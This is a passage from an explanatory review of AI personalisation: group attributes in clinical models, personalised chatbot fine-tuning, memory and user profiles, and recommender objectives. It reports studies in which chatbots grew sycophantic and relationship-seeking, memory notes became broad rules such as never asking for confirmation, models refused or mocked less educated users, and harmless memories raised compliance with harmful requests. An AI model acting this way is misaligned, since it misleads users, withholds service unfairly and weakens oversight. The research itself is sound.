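Cornelis and colleagues extended the earlier proof from yes-or-no predictions to models that predict a number. For these models, the limit depends on how much the gain varies from person to person. If the gain varies little, many more attributes may be testable.

They applied this to hospital stays, adding age band and race to a model and testing it on 13,337 patients. When the model predicted whether a stay would exceed three days, its predictions for younger non-white patients got 2.2 percentage points worse. But even the best test for a gain of 0.2 points, the researchers' threshold, would have been wrong more than 40% of the time. When a model predicted the length of the stay instead, predictions improved slightly for all four groups. In that case the formula did not rule out a reliable test, but this doesn't guarantee that the test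 they used was reliable.

Personalisation can also change how well a doctor can understand a prediction. The explanations in this study rank the inputs that affected a prediction most. One check is to remove the top inputs and see whether the prediction changes much. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete. Cornelis and colleagues prove that explanations can get better or worse while accuracy stays the same. For example, adding a blood test to a model that already detects pneumonia perfectly from X-rays can split the credit between the two, so a doctor can no longer see that the X-ray was enough. In the model of length of stay, explanations got worse by this measure for both groups over 45, although their predictions improved.

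### What to do about a harmed group

The simplest remedy is to drop the attribute for everyone, but this takes the benefit away from the groups that gained. In the sleep apnoea data, dropping age and sex would prevent wrong predictions for about four patients but cause them for about fifteen others. The error rate for women under 30 would go back up from 26.8% to 38.1%. Cornelis and colleagues cite research in which models of heart disease risk often predict better when they include sex and race, because the disease follows different patterns in different groups.

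Dropping an attribute also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it, since medical notes and images can reveal a patient's race even after direct references to it are removed. A developer could predict the missing label instead of asking for it. But *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, a 2026 paper on a method that can use such predictions, warns that they assign sensitive labels to people who never gave them, and are sometimes wrong. It advises against using them to decide how to treat individuals.

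It is usually better to use the generic model only for the groups that get worse predictions from personalisation. In the artificial example, this would cut total errors from 24 to 0. In the sleep apnoea data, it would reduce overall error from 19.4% to about 19%, and no group would do worse than under the generic model. A group might still do better with another group's predictions, so the developer would have to check for envy again.

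Developers can go further and give each group whichever of the generic, personalised and decoupled models works best for it. This could greatly help Black women in the kidney study. But the more models a developer tries on a small group, the more likely one of them will look good by luck, so the final choice needs testing on new patients.

For many small groups, no test will settle whether using the attribute helps. The amount of evidence required should then depend on how much providing the attribute burdens the patient or puts them at risk. A hospital already knows a patient's age, so a probable gain may be enough reason to use it. If the model needs a biopsy, or an answer that could harm the patient if it leaked, the developer should have good evidence that using this information helps the people who have to provide it.

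## Fitting a chatbot to one person's preferences

Personalising by a group attribute adjusts a model's output in the same way for everyone in the group. Chatbot developers can also fit answers to a single person in two main ways. They can describe the person in the prompt, the text a chatbot receives before it answers, or they can train the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, on the person's past choices between answers.

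For the college chatbot that neglected the Pell Grant, the first method could be as simple as a hidden note that the student's family has little money. The note works at once, and the student can correct it if the developer displays it. But somebody has to realise that family income matters and record it. With the second method, a student who keeps choosing answers about costs could get more of them without mentioning money. The developer needs enough of her choices to train on, though, and she can't read the result of the training.

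Commercial chatbots mostly personalise through prompts containing users' own instructions and notes from earlier conversations. Researchers have developed many methods that adjust a model's weights instead, but have usually tested them on users simulated by language models. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the real people whose data it had used.

### How personalised fine-tuning works

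*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weight-based method used in PRISM-X. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. The method adds a few extra lists that don't correspond to any words in front of the prompt. Together, these extra lists form the user embedding, which serves as the user model. Training adjusts the embedding and the language model's weights together to make the answers a person chose more likely.

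PRISM-X used ten such lists per person. Each person's embedding was a mixture of ten components shared by all users, so only the amounts of the ten components differed between people. Sharing the components makes it possible to train on very little data from each person.

Each training record contains a question $x$, the answer the person preferred $y_1$, the answer they rejected $y_2$, and the person's identifier $u$. The method first measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer:

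$$m(u) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x, u)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x, u)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ converts the shift into a predicted probability that the person prefers $y_1$. Before training, the shift is 0 and the prediction is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other, then with $\beta = 0.5$, as in PRISM-X, the shift is 0.69 and the prediction is 67%.

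Training minimises the average over all records of

$$-\big[\, \alpha \log \sigma(m(u)) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(m(u_0)) \,\big]$$

The first term uses the person's own embedding. The second makes the same comparison with a generic embedding, $u_0$, as if nobody knew who had made the choice. PRISM-X gave the two terms equal weight. Everyone's choices train the generic embedding, so it reflects what their preferences have in common, and it combines those preferences by the same hidden voting rule as other pooled training.

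### The default user

Anyone who was not in the training data gets the generic embedding, which amounts to a default user. In a test with ten annotators, Li and colleagues set seven to prefer the longer of any two summaries and three to prefer the shorter. With the generic embedding, the trained model wrote long summaries, much like those from ordinary pooled fine-tuning, so a new user who liked short summaries would have got long ones.

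The three annotators with the minority preference had their own embeddings, and the model produced empty summaries for them. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary is the best possible answer for someone who always prefers the shorter one. But a real person who picks the shorter of two summaries still wants a summary. The mistake resembles ranking videos by viewing time, since both systems optimise for a pattern in someone's choices well past the point where it reflects what they want.

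The default user also depends on who supplied the data. PRISM-X used *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models in 2023. They came from 75 countries, an unusually wide range, but nearly two-thirds were born in Europe or the United States and only 4% in Asia. About 59% were native English speakers, and a similar share had a university degree. A new user in Indonesia would start with a default based almost entirely on the preferences of people elsewhere.

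A chatbot need not treat newcomers as default users for long. In Li and colleagues' method, a written description can supplement the generic embedding. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) treat each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few basic scoring rules, so they only have to estimate the weights, which they do from ten responses. Real people preferred the resulting answers to those of the default GPT-4o in 67% of comparisons, although that figure alone doesn't separate the benefit of fitting each person from a general improvement in the answers.

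### Four chatbots, compared blind

In September 2025, 530 of the original PRISM participants, born in 52 countries and living in 32, returned for the PRISM-X experiment. Each compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was the unmodified 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The researchers had fine-tuned two more versions of it on the 2023 ratings, one with a separate embedding for each participant and the other on everyone's pooled choices. The fourth chatbot was given a description of the participant in its prompt.

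Participants wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four chatbots and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them, rating them from 0 to 100 and stating the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. They did this four times, once each on any subject, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing, which the original dataset had not covered. The table shows ratings and prices as differences from those for the off-the-shelf model.

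| Chatbot | Favourite first reply | Rating | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Off the shelf | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the off-the-shelf one, including in conversations about wellbeing. The prices were hypothetical, since nobody could actually buy a subscription.

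Participants' behaviour during the conversations was a poor guide to which chatbot they preferred. The chatbot a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72% of the time. But behavioural measures, such as which chatbot they wrote to first and how much they typed, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. A company that trained on such behaviour would often fit the chatbot to the wrong preference.

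### How much individual fitting added

The fairest comparison for individual fine-tuning is the pooled model, which was trained the same way but without information about who made each choice. Pooled fine-tuning produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings, and including that information added only 1.5 points out of 100. In the full rankings, participants placed the individually tuned model above the pooled one about 51% of the time, and the difference in how often each came first was not statistically significant.

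Even the 1.5-point gap is uncertain, because technical failures affected about 7% of conversations and were most common with the pooled model. The researchers adjusted for this, but the gap shrank to 0.4 points when they instead excluded every participant who had seen an error. The fine-tuned models still outperformed the off-the-shelf one in every such check.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people from many countries want much the same things from a chatbot. A pooled model can also infer something about a person from their question alone, since people who ask about prayer may want a different kind of answer from people who ask about tax. If participants returned to the subjects they had raised two years earlier, the pooled model was already partly fitted to them.

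The individual model also had little data, since participants gave an average of only 46 ratings each. And a small average gain could hide a larger one for people with unusual tastes, like the opera fans on the video service. Kirk and colleagues leave the question of who gains most to future work with more data.

The training data were two years old, and in that time the share of participants using language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Their stated preferences were steadier. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed it still represented them, although nearly half edited it when invited to.

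### Longer answers, and why the prompts did badly

First replies from the fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the off-the-shelf model and 262 for the prompted one. The fine-tuned models' replies were only about eight words longer than the off-the-shelf model's, but every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing a reply by 1.57. The table shows how much of each chatbot's advantage or disadvantage remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Odds above 1 mean that participants chose the chatbot's first reply more often than the off-the-shelf model's.

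| Chatbot | Odds of first choice | Adjusted for length | Rating | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 1.46 | 1.14 | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.31 | 1.02 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.98 | −3.6 | −2.0 |

Some of the fine-tuned models' success therefore came from writing slightly longer answers. The adjustment for length may overcorrect, however, since a longer answer can be better because it contains more useful information.

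Length also explains much of the experiment's worst result, that adding personal information to the prompt did more harm than good. After adjustment for length, participants were about as likely to choose the prompted model's first reply as the off-the-shelf model's. More detailed descriptions helped little. Ratings differed by less than a point between participants whose prompt contained only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, and those whose prompt also summarised their written preferences and past choices. Participants given a version of Llama with 70 billion weights rated the prompted chatbot six points lower than those given the small version.

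This is weak evidence against the prompts in commercial chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues had not tuned their prompts and, as they point out, more advanced models probably make better use of such information. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots answer better when they receive a short profile of the user, based on 1,000 cases from a Chinese chatbot. A trained reward model and a simulated user judge the answers instead of the users themselves, so a blind comparison of the best current models by the people they are meant to fit would still be valuable.

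### What the fine-tuning amplified

To see what else had changed, the researchers had another language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. These included sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant), relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences or acting like a friend), and specificity (concrete content suited to the user instead of generic advice). The last column of the table shows how much higher participants rated a conversation for each extra point on the trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

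| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Effect on rating per point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.2 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |

If these associations are causal, greater specificity added about 2.2 points to the fine-tuned models' ratings, sycophancy about 1.1 and relationship-seeking about 0.7. Participants would then have been rewarding something useful more than flattery. The sycophancy was also mild. Even the individually tuned model, which was the most sycophantic, averaged 3.1 out of 10 for sycophancy.

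Training makes the chosen answers more likely, along with whatever they have in common, whether the person chose them for good or bad reasons. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are about to quit their job without another one lined up may enjoy hearing how brave they are and give the conversation a high rating. If they can't pay the rent two months later, the training can't take that into account, because they gave the rating before it happened.

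The flattery also built up within conversations. When a participant became more sycophantic towards a fine-tuned model, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic too. The model's sycophancy also affected the participant's, but more weakly. Participants spent less than an hour on the whole experiment, so it can't show the effects of months of use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study by Google DeepMind, several changes in how people dealt with chatbots came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation.

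### Simulated users against the people they imitated

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details, their description of a good chatbot and their account of their own values. It ranked the chatbots after either reading the participant's four real conversations or holding its own conversations with the chatbots. The table compares its rankings with the participant's. The bottom row shows how consistent people are by comparing participants' rankings with their own ratings of the same conversations.

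| Source of the ranking | Same favourite | Pairs of chatbots in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's | 40% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The simulated users did much better when scores were averaged over everyone. Their overall scores for the four chatbots correlated with the participants' at 0.98 and 0.99. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four chatbots, and the version that read the real conversations ranked the two fine-tuned models in the wrong order.

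Averages can be right even when individual judgements are poor, because some errors cancel out. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot it saw first as the best 45% of the time and the one it saw last only 7%. The order was shuffled, so over many trials this bias favoured no chatbot, but it still distorted the individual rankings.

The simulated users also favoured stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people raised abortion or British immigration policy. They were much more alike than real people, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. They flattered the chatbots far more, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for real people. As the simulated users became more flattering, the fine-tuned models became less flattering, the opposite of what happened with real people. A developer who tested only on simulated users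 could therefore miss the build-up of flattery.

Much personalisation research depends on such tests. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reviews 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference on language technology, and counts 14 that relied mainly on synthetic data. Li and colleagues evaluated their method by having GPT-4o play PRISM participants. On their main test of 76 replies, its win rate against ordinary pooled fine-tuning was between 62% and 66%, compared with about 51% among the real participants in PRISM-X. The figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides, which raises the rate above 50% even when the methods are equally good.

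Simulated users like these can help a developer discard a method that is clearly worse on average. They are a poor way to check whether a chatbot suits a particular person, which is the purpose of personalisation, or to choose between two methods as close as individual and pooled fine-tuning. GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since trained simulators specifically to imitate people. These may do better, which developers can check by comparing each simulated user's judgements with those of the person it imitates.

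### Which data people are willing to share

At the end of the experiment, participants considered six kinds of data that a chatbot could use to adapt to them. For each, they rated from 0 to 100 how much more useful it would make the chatbot, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. Kirk and colleagues call a method of collecting data active if users deliberately provide it and passive if the system infers it or obtains it another way. The scores below are averages of the three ratings.

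| Data | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Age, gender, education and similar facts | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 36 |

The participants had volunteered twice for studies that collected their ratings, so they may be more comfortable sharing ratings than most people are. But that would not easily explain the large gap between active and passive methods.

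Participants therefore found individual fine-tuning on ratings acceptable, and it worked in the experiment, though only slightly better than the pooled version, which needs no individual profiles. Many user profiles rely on the kinds of data that were less popular with participants. The profiles in Hong and colleagues' benchmark include the user's age, the price range of their device and a stage of life inferred from their conversations.

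Participants rated chat history, the data that a chatbot with memory depends on, at about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for leaving them in control.

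## What memory and user profiles do to a chatbot's answers and its users

Some PRISM-X participants were uneasy about chat history, which ChatGPT's memory draws on. The memory is text, and software adds some of it to the prompt when a user starts a conversation. It can affect the answer only through the content of that text and how the model uses it.

### How ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024. At first ChatGPT saved short notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". These notes tended to go out of date, according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past conversations and picks out what to keep. The June 2026 version relies mainly on this process. It also revises notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore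 in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

A long history won't fit in a prompt, so a system has to select from it. A common method inserts the few stored passages most similar to the question, much as a recommender matches posts to a user. But a passage on the right subject can still be useless. For example, a note that somebody's father died of a heart attack doesn't help answer a question about how many chambers the heart has.

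Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored and see which information it used to personalise an answer, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports. Removing a fact completely takes more work. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the fact, then to remove it from any summary, archived chat, file or connected app that contains it.

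ChatGPT's memory scored higher on OpenAI's own tests in 2026 than in 2025, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate over time. None of these goals covers leaving out a fact that is true and current but irrelevant to the question.

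### What ends up in the notes

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. Users had asked for 4% of them. ChatGPT saved the rest unprompted, although OpenAI describes saved memories in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some, but probably too few to explain the difference from OpenAI's description.

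Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. A memory can reuse a user's words and still misrepresent the user. GPT-4o's ratings of how well the history supported each memory are more useful. The model rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased by users, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but could be wrong if the user was choosing music for a friend.

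Some of that 9% may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files users had uploaded. Even so, the 65 people who had any memories averaged nearly three doubtful notes each, and each note can affect many later answers.

Mistakes about health matter more than mistakes about music. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information, and ChatGPT had again saved over 95% of memories without being asked. It tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses, so someone who mentioned a bad week of sleep could be recorded as having insomnia. Both studies used data from before the June 2026 version, which may handle temporary facts better.

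### When a request becomes a rule

An accurate note can also do harm if the chatbot applies it too widely. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, describe two ways this happens. The model may write the note too broadly, so that "no need to check with me", said during a routine clean-up of files, becomes a rule never to ask for confirmation. Or the model may record the original limits but later ignore them.

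In one experiment, users told five Claude models about a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness rather than advice. Other users described a setback, such as a failed exam, and complained that it happened because people had reassured them instead of correcting them. The models wrote notes with Anthropic's memory tool, which lets a model read and write files that persist between sessions. In a new session, with a note in the prompt, the models judged the user's work. The table gives some of the larger effects alongside more typical ones.

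| Note asks for | What the model did | Model | Without note | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Missed errors in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Missed errors in the user's mathematics | Opus 4.7 | 16% | 22% |
| Kindness | Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Strictness | Found flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | 1% | 60% |
| Strictness | Preferred the user's stronger poem | Opus 4.7 | 55% | 24% |

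Someone who wants a chatbot to be kind after their pet dies has not asked it to overlook mistakes in their algebra. The notes about strictness did more harm than those about kindness, perhaps because more of them stated an explicit rule for judging the user's work (92%, compared with 48%).

Liang and colleagues scripted the conversations and included a note in every prompt, whatever the task. A system that retrieved notes only for related questions might do less harm, since a conversation about a dead pet has little in common with a mathematics problem.

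### Benefits and risks that researchers expected

Before ChatGPT had a memory, Hannah Rose Kirk, who later led PRISM-X, and her colleagues listed the likely effects of personalised chatbots in *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen et al., 2023). They drew on research into language models, recommenders and social media. Their list is best read as a set of hypotheses.

| Level | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
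|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to get a result | Effort: unpaid work giving feedback |
| Individual | Utility: answers that fit the user's needs, knowledge and values | Addiction and over-reliance; more uniform behaviour and stronger existing biases |
| Individual | Autonomy: more control over the model | Profiling: assumptions based on demographics or location |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Treating software as human; loss of privacy |
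| Society | Inclusion: better service for disabled people and speakers of neglected dialects | Unequal access for people who can't afford it |
| Society | Diversity: answers that represent more points of view | Polarisation |
| Society | Participation: more people shape the models | Malicious use, such as fraud and manipulation |
| Society | Higher productivity | Lost jobs; environmental costs |

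Many of the risks come from the same qualities as the benefits. People may come to depend on a chatbot that suits them well, and may tell a sympathetic one more than they meant to. Kirk and colleagues also point out that some risks arise when a system works badly and others when it works too well. Experiments have since tested several of the predictions about individuals. The experiments described here did not measure effects on polarisation, jobs or the environment, which are much harder to test.

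### How personal information changed the answers of 13 models

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured three effects of giving a model personal information. Each model answered questions with no personal data, with a profile, with memories, and with both. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotions and preferences. The memories were invented conversations that were close in subject to the question but contained nothing that helped answer it.

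Irrelevant personalisation means bringing up personal details that the question doesn't call for. The researchers used questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (heavy use of irrelevant details) to 5 (none), and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful. For each of 100 requests for advice, the researchers collected about twenty possible suggestions and marked which ones would help each of 50 different people. The score is the share of these that the model gave:

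$$\text{useful options included} = \frac{|C \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of suggestions useful to that person and $C$ is the set of suggestions the answer contains. If ten suggestions would be useful and the answer contains four of them, the score is 40%.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used disputes from a Reddit forum in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, along with invented questions that called for a neutral answer. A language model scored how far each answer moved from a general answer towards the user's view. The table averages the scores of all 13 models, and a higher score is better.

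| Measure | No personal data | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Includes useful options | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Resists sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as average degradation of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are the falls, in points, between having no personal data and having both kinds, so 61.7% is not the share of answers that were sycophantic.

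The profile did more damage than the memories, partly because it went into every prompt, while the system retrieved memories only when a question seemed to need them. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched sides, which is strong evidence that the stated preference caused the slant.

Models also differed in how well they avoided irrelevant details. With both kinds of personal data, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. Giving a model a profile therefore does not inevitably lead to irrelevant personalisation.

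The benchmark is a stress test, and its scores probably overstate the harm in ordinary use, because real users often ask questions for which personal information is helpful. The measure of narrowing also favours long lists, so an answer with four excellent suggestions can score lower than one with ten adequate ones. Adding a profile reduced accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 4.3%. Some of the sycophancy was present without any profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash already sided with the person in 67.5% of cases where that person was clearly in the wrong.

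The researchers tested one remedy on five models with both a profile and memories. Before each answer, they had the model consider whether it needed the personal information. The table shows average scores for the five models.

| Measure | Before | After | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant details | 53 | 91 | 100 |
| Includes useful options | 35 | 43 | 81 |
| Resists sycophancy | 12 | 40 | 81 |

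The remedy nearly eliminated irrelevant details but did little about missing options. A model can easily drop a needless mention of someone's job. But when the person wants advice, their job may well be relevant, so the model keeps using it and can still leave out options they would have found useful.

Personal context can also weaken a chatbot's safety behaviour. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that harmless memories made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

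### Worse answers for some kinds of user

A profile can also make a chatbot's answers worse by suggesting that the user is uneducated or foreign. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The correct option was the same for every user, so adapting to the user could not justify a wrong answer.

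GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all did worse on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. Claude sometimes declined because the question seemed too technical for the person, though it answered the same question correctly for others.

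These models are old, and language models wrote many of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, but a chatbot's memory can now supply similar details without the user repeating them.

The way people write also gives clues about who they are. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports lower accuracy when questions are rewritten from standard American English into other varieties of English. Its main comparison exaggerates the effect because it includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in the standard version. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100%, so random mistakes alone would lower it.

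In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 versions of real writing requests, varying the fluency of the English, and tested 34 models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did imitate weak vocabulary and organisation. Overall, the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. This matching hurts people who want help with a job application precisely because their English is weak.

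In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents that helped real users in America with retail tasks also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of standard American English. The difference was nearly 12 percentage points among people aged 35 to 54 and 19 points among those aged 55 and over. The gap between dialects remained after statistical adjustment for education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

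These results could have two causes that call for different remedies. If a model gives worse answers because of information about the user, as in the experiment with biographies, the developer can keep that information out of the prompt. If the model misinterprets the user's writing, hiding their background won't help, but storing what they meant in earlier conversations might. Kirk and colleagues hoped for this benefit, but these studies did not test it.

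### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* reports a five-day Google DeepMind experiment on how memory and user profiles affect people. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to a generic chatbot, one that received summaries of their earlier sessions, or one that received a description based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as knowing them much better than the generic one.

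Closeness to the chatbot grew by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and personalisation did not significantly affect its level or growth. The table compares the personalised groups with the generic one, using effect sizes in standard deviations; "none" means no statistically significant difference. The last column shows which outcomes the researchers committed to testing before the study, which makes a chance finding less likely.

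| Outcome | Memory | Survey | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | None | None | Yes |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | None | None | Yes |
| Self-reported disclosure | None | None | Yes |
| Regret | None | None | Yes |
| Comfort asking experts for advice | None | +0.29 | Yes |
| Comfort asking friends for advice | None | None | Yes |
| Advice uptake after the first session | −0.35 | −0.41 | No |
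| Accepting plausible suggestions | +0.17 | None | No |
| Growth in disclosures counted in the logs | +0.08 per session | None | No |

Advice uptake fell nearly as much in the memory group as in the survey group after the first session, when the memory chatbot had nothing to remember. The fall is therefore weak evidence that people dislike advice from a chatbot that knows too much about them. Both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise, which the generic one lacked, and those instructions may have put people off. Uptake then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group, which had closed about half the gap by the fifth day.

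People in the memory group may also have revealed more without realising it. The number of personal details in their messages grew faster than in the generic group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. They averaged 3.3 details against the generic group's 3.0, a small difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

The results on human advisers are harder to interpret. People in the generic and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts, though only the difference for experts was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a file of survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person. They changed their planned analysis of this outcome, which weakens the evidence a little.

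Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the changes that all groups shared. Five days of thinking about relationships and answering the same questions could have had some effect even without a chatbot. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, but the researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones.

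### Why the answers changed more than the people

Personal information greatly changed the answers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark but barely affected how people felt in the DeepMind trial. One reason is that the two studies used different kinds of questions. The benchmark supplied details that models should mostly have ignored, whereas someone's history matters a great deal in relationship advice. The generic chatbot in the trial could also use everything a participant had told it that day. The personalised chatbots also had instructions on how to personalise and information from earlier sessions or the survey, but that information may add little once somebody has explained the problem.

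The trial also measured different outcomes. Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot and how appropriate its answers were, but nobody checked whether the advice was balanced or had left out a good option. The ratings might not reveal such an omission, because participants wouldn't know about a suggestion they never saw. In Wang and colleagues' study, people's ratings of usefulness also did not track the changes in the answers.

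The trial is fairly good evidence that a week of being remembered by a chatbot does not by itself make people much more attached to it. It provides little evidence about whether personalised answers are as good as generic ones. It may be least informative about the users whom Poole-Dayan and colleagues worried about, since about two-thirds of the participants had a university degree. A better test of answer quality would take questions from a wide range of real users, answer each with memory on and off, and ask experts to judge both answers without knowing which was which.

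## Whose interests the system serves and who is left out

A system can model a person accurately and still serve mainly somebody else's interests. A shop that knows which walking boots a customer would like best may show her the pair that earns the shop the most. The recommendation depends on how much weight the shop's objective gives to her interests relative to its own and those of the brands it sells.

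### Three interests in one score

One formula covers rankings that serve several parties. The score of item $i$ for user $u$ is:

$$\text{score}(i,u) = w_U\,U_{iu} + w_P\,P_{iu} + w_S\,S_{iu}$$

Here $U$ is the item's expected value to the user, $P$ its value to the platform and $S$ its value to the seller or advertiser. The weights $w$ set how much each party counts. Suppose a shop predicts the following values for one customer and three pairs of boots:

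| Boots | Customer | Shop | Brand | Score if only she counts | Score with equal weights | Score if the shop counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 19 |

If the system gives the customer's interests and the shop's equal weight, her favourite pair comes first. Doubling the shop's weight reverses the list. Both rankings are equally personalised and accurate because they use the same predictions about her. She can't tell from the list which weights produced it.

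Giving the buyer's and seller's gains equal weight can hide how unevenly those gains are split. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, propose adding the buyer's surplus (the most she would pay, minus the price) to the seller's revenue (the price). The price then cancels out, and the system favours whatever the buyer would pay most for. Boots worth $120 to her and priced at $115 score 5 + 115 = 120. Boots worth $110 to her and priced at $60 score 50 + 60 = 110. The system favours the first pair, although she would gain $5 from it and $50 from the other.

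The result also depends on what counts as the seller's benefit. If the two pairs cost the shop $90 and $30, and the formula uses profit instead of revenue, their scores become 30 and 80, so the second pair ranks higher. Heymann and colleagues, who worked for the advertising company Criteo, tested their method only on simulated shoppers, since real sales records don't show the most a buyer would have paid. They argue that designers should state whether a recommender works for the buyer or the seller, which few shops do.

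### What happened when researchers removed advertisements or targeting

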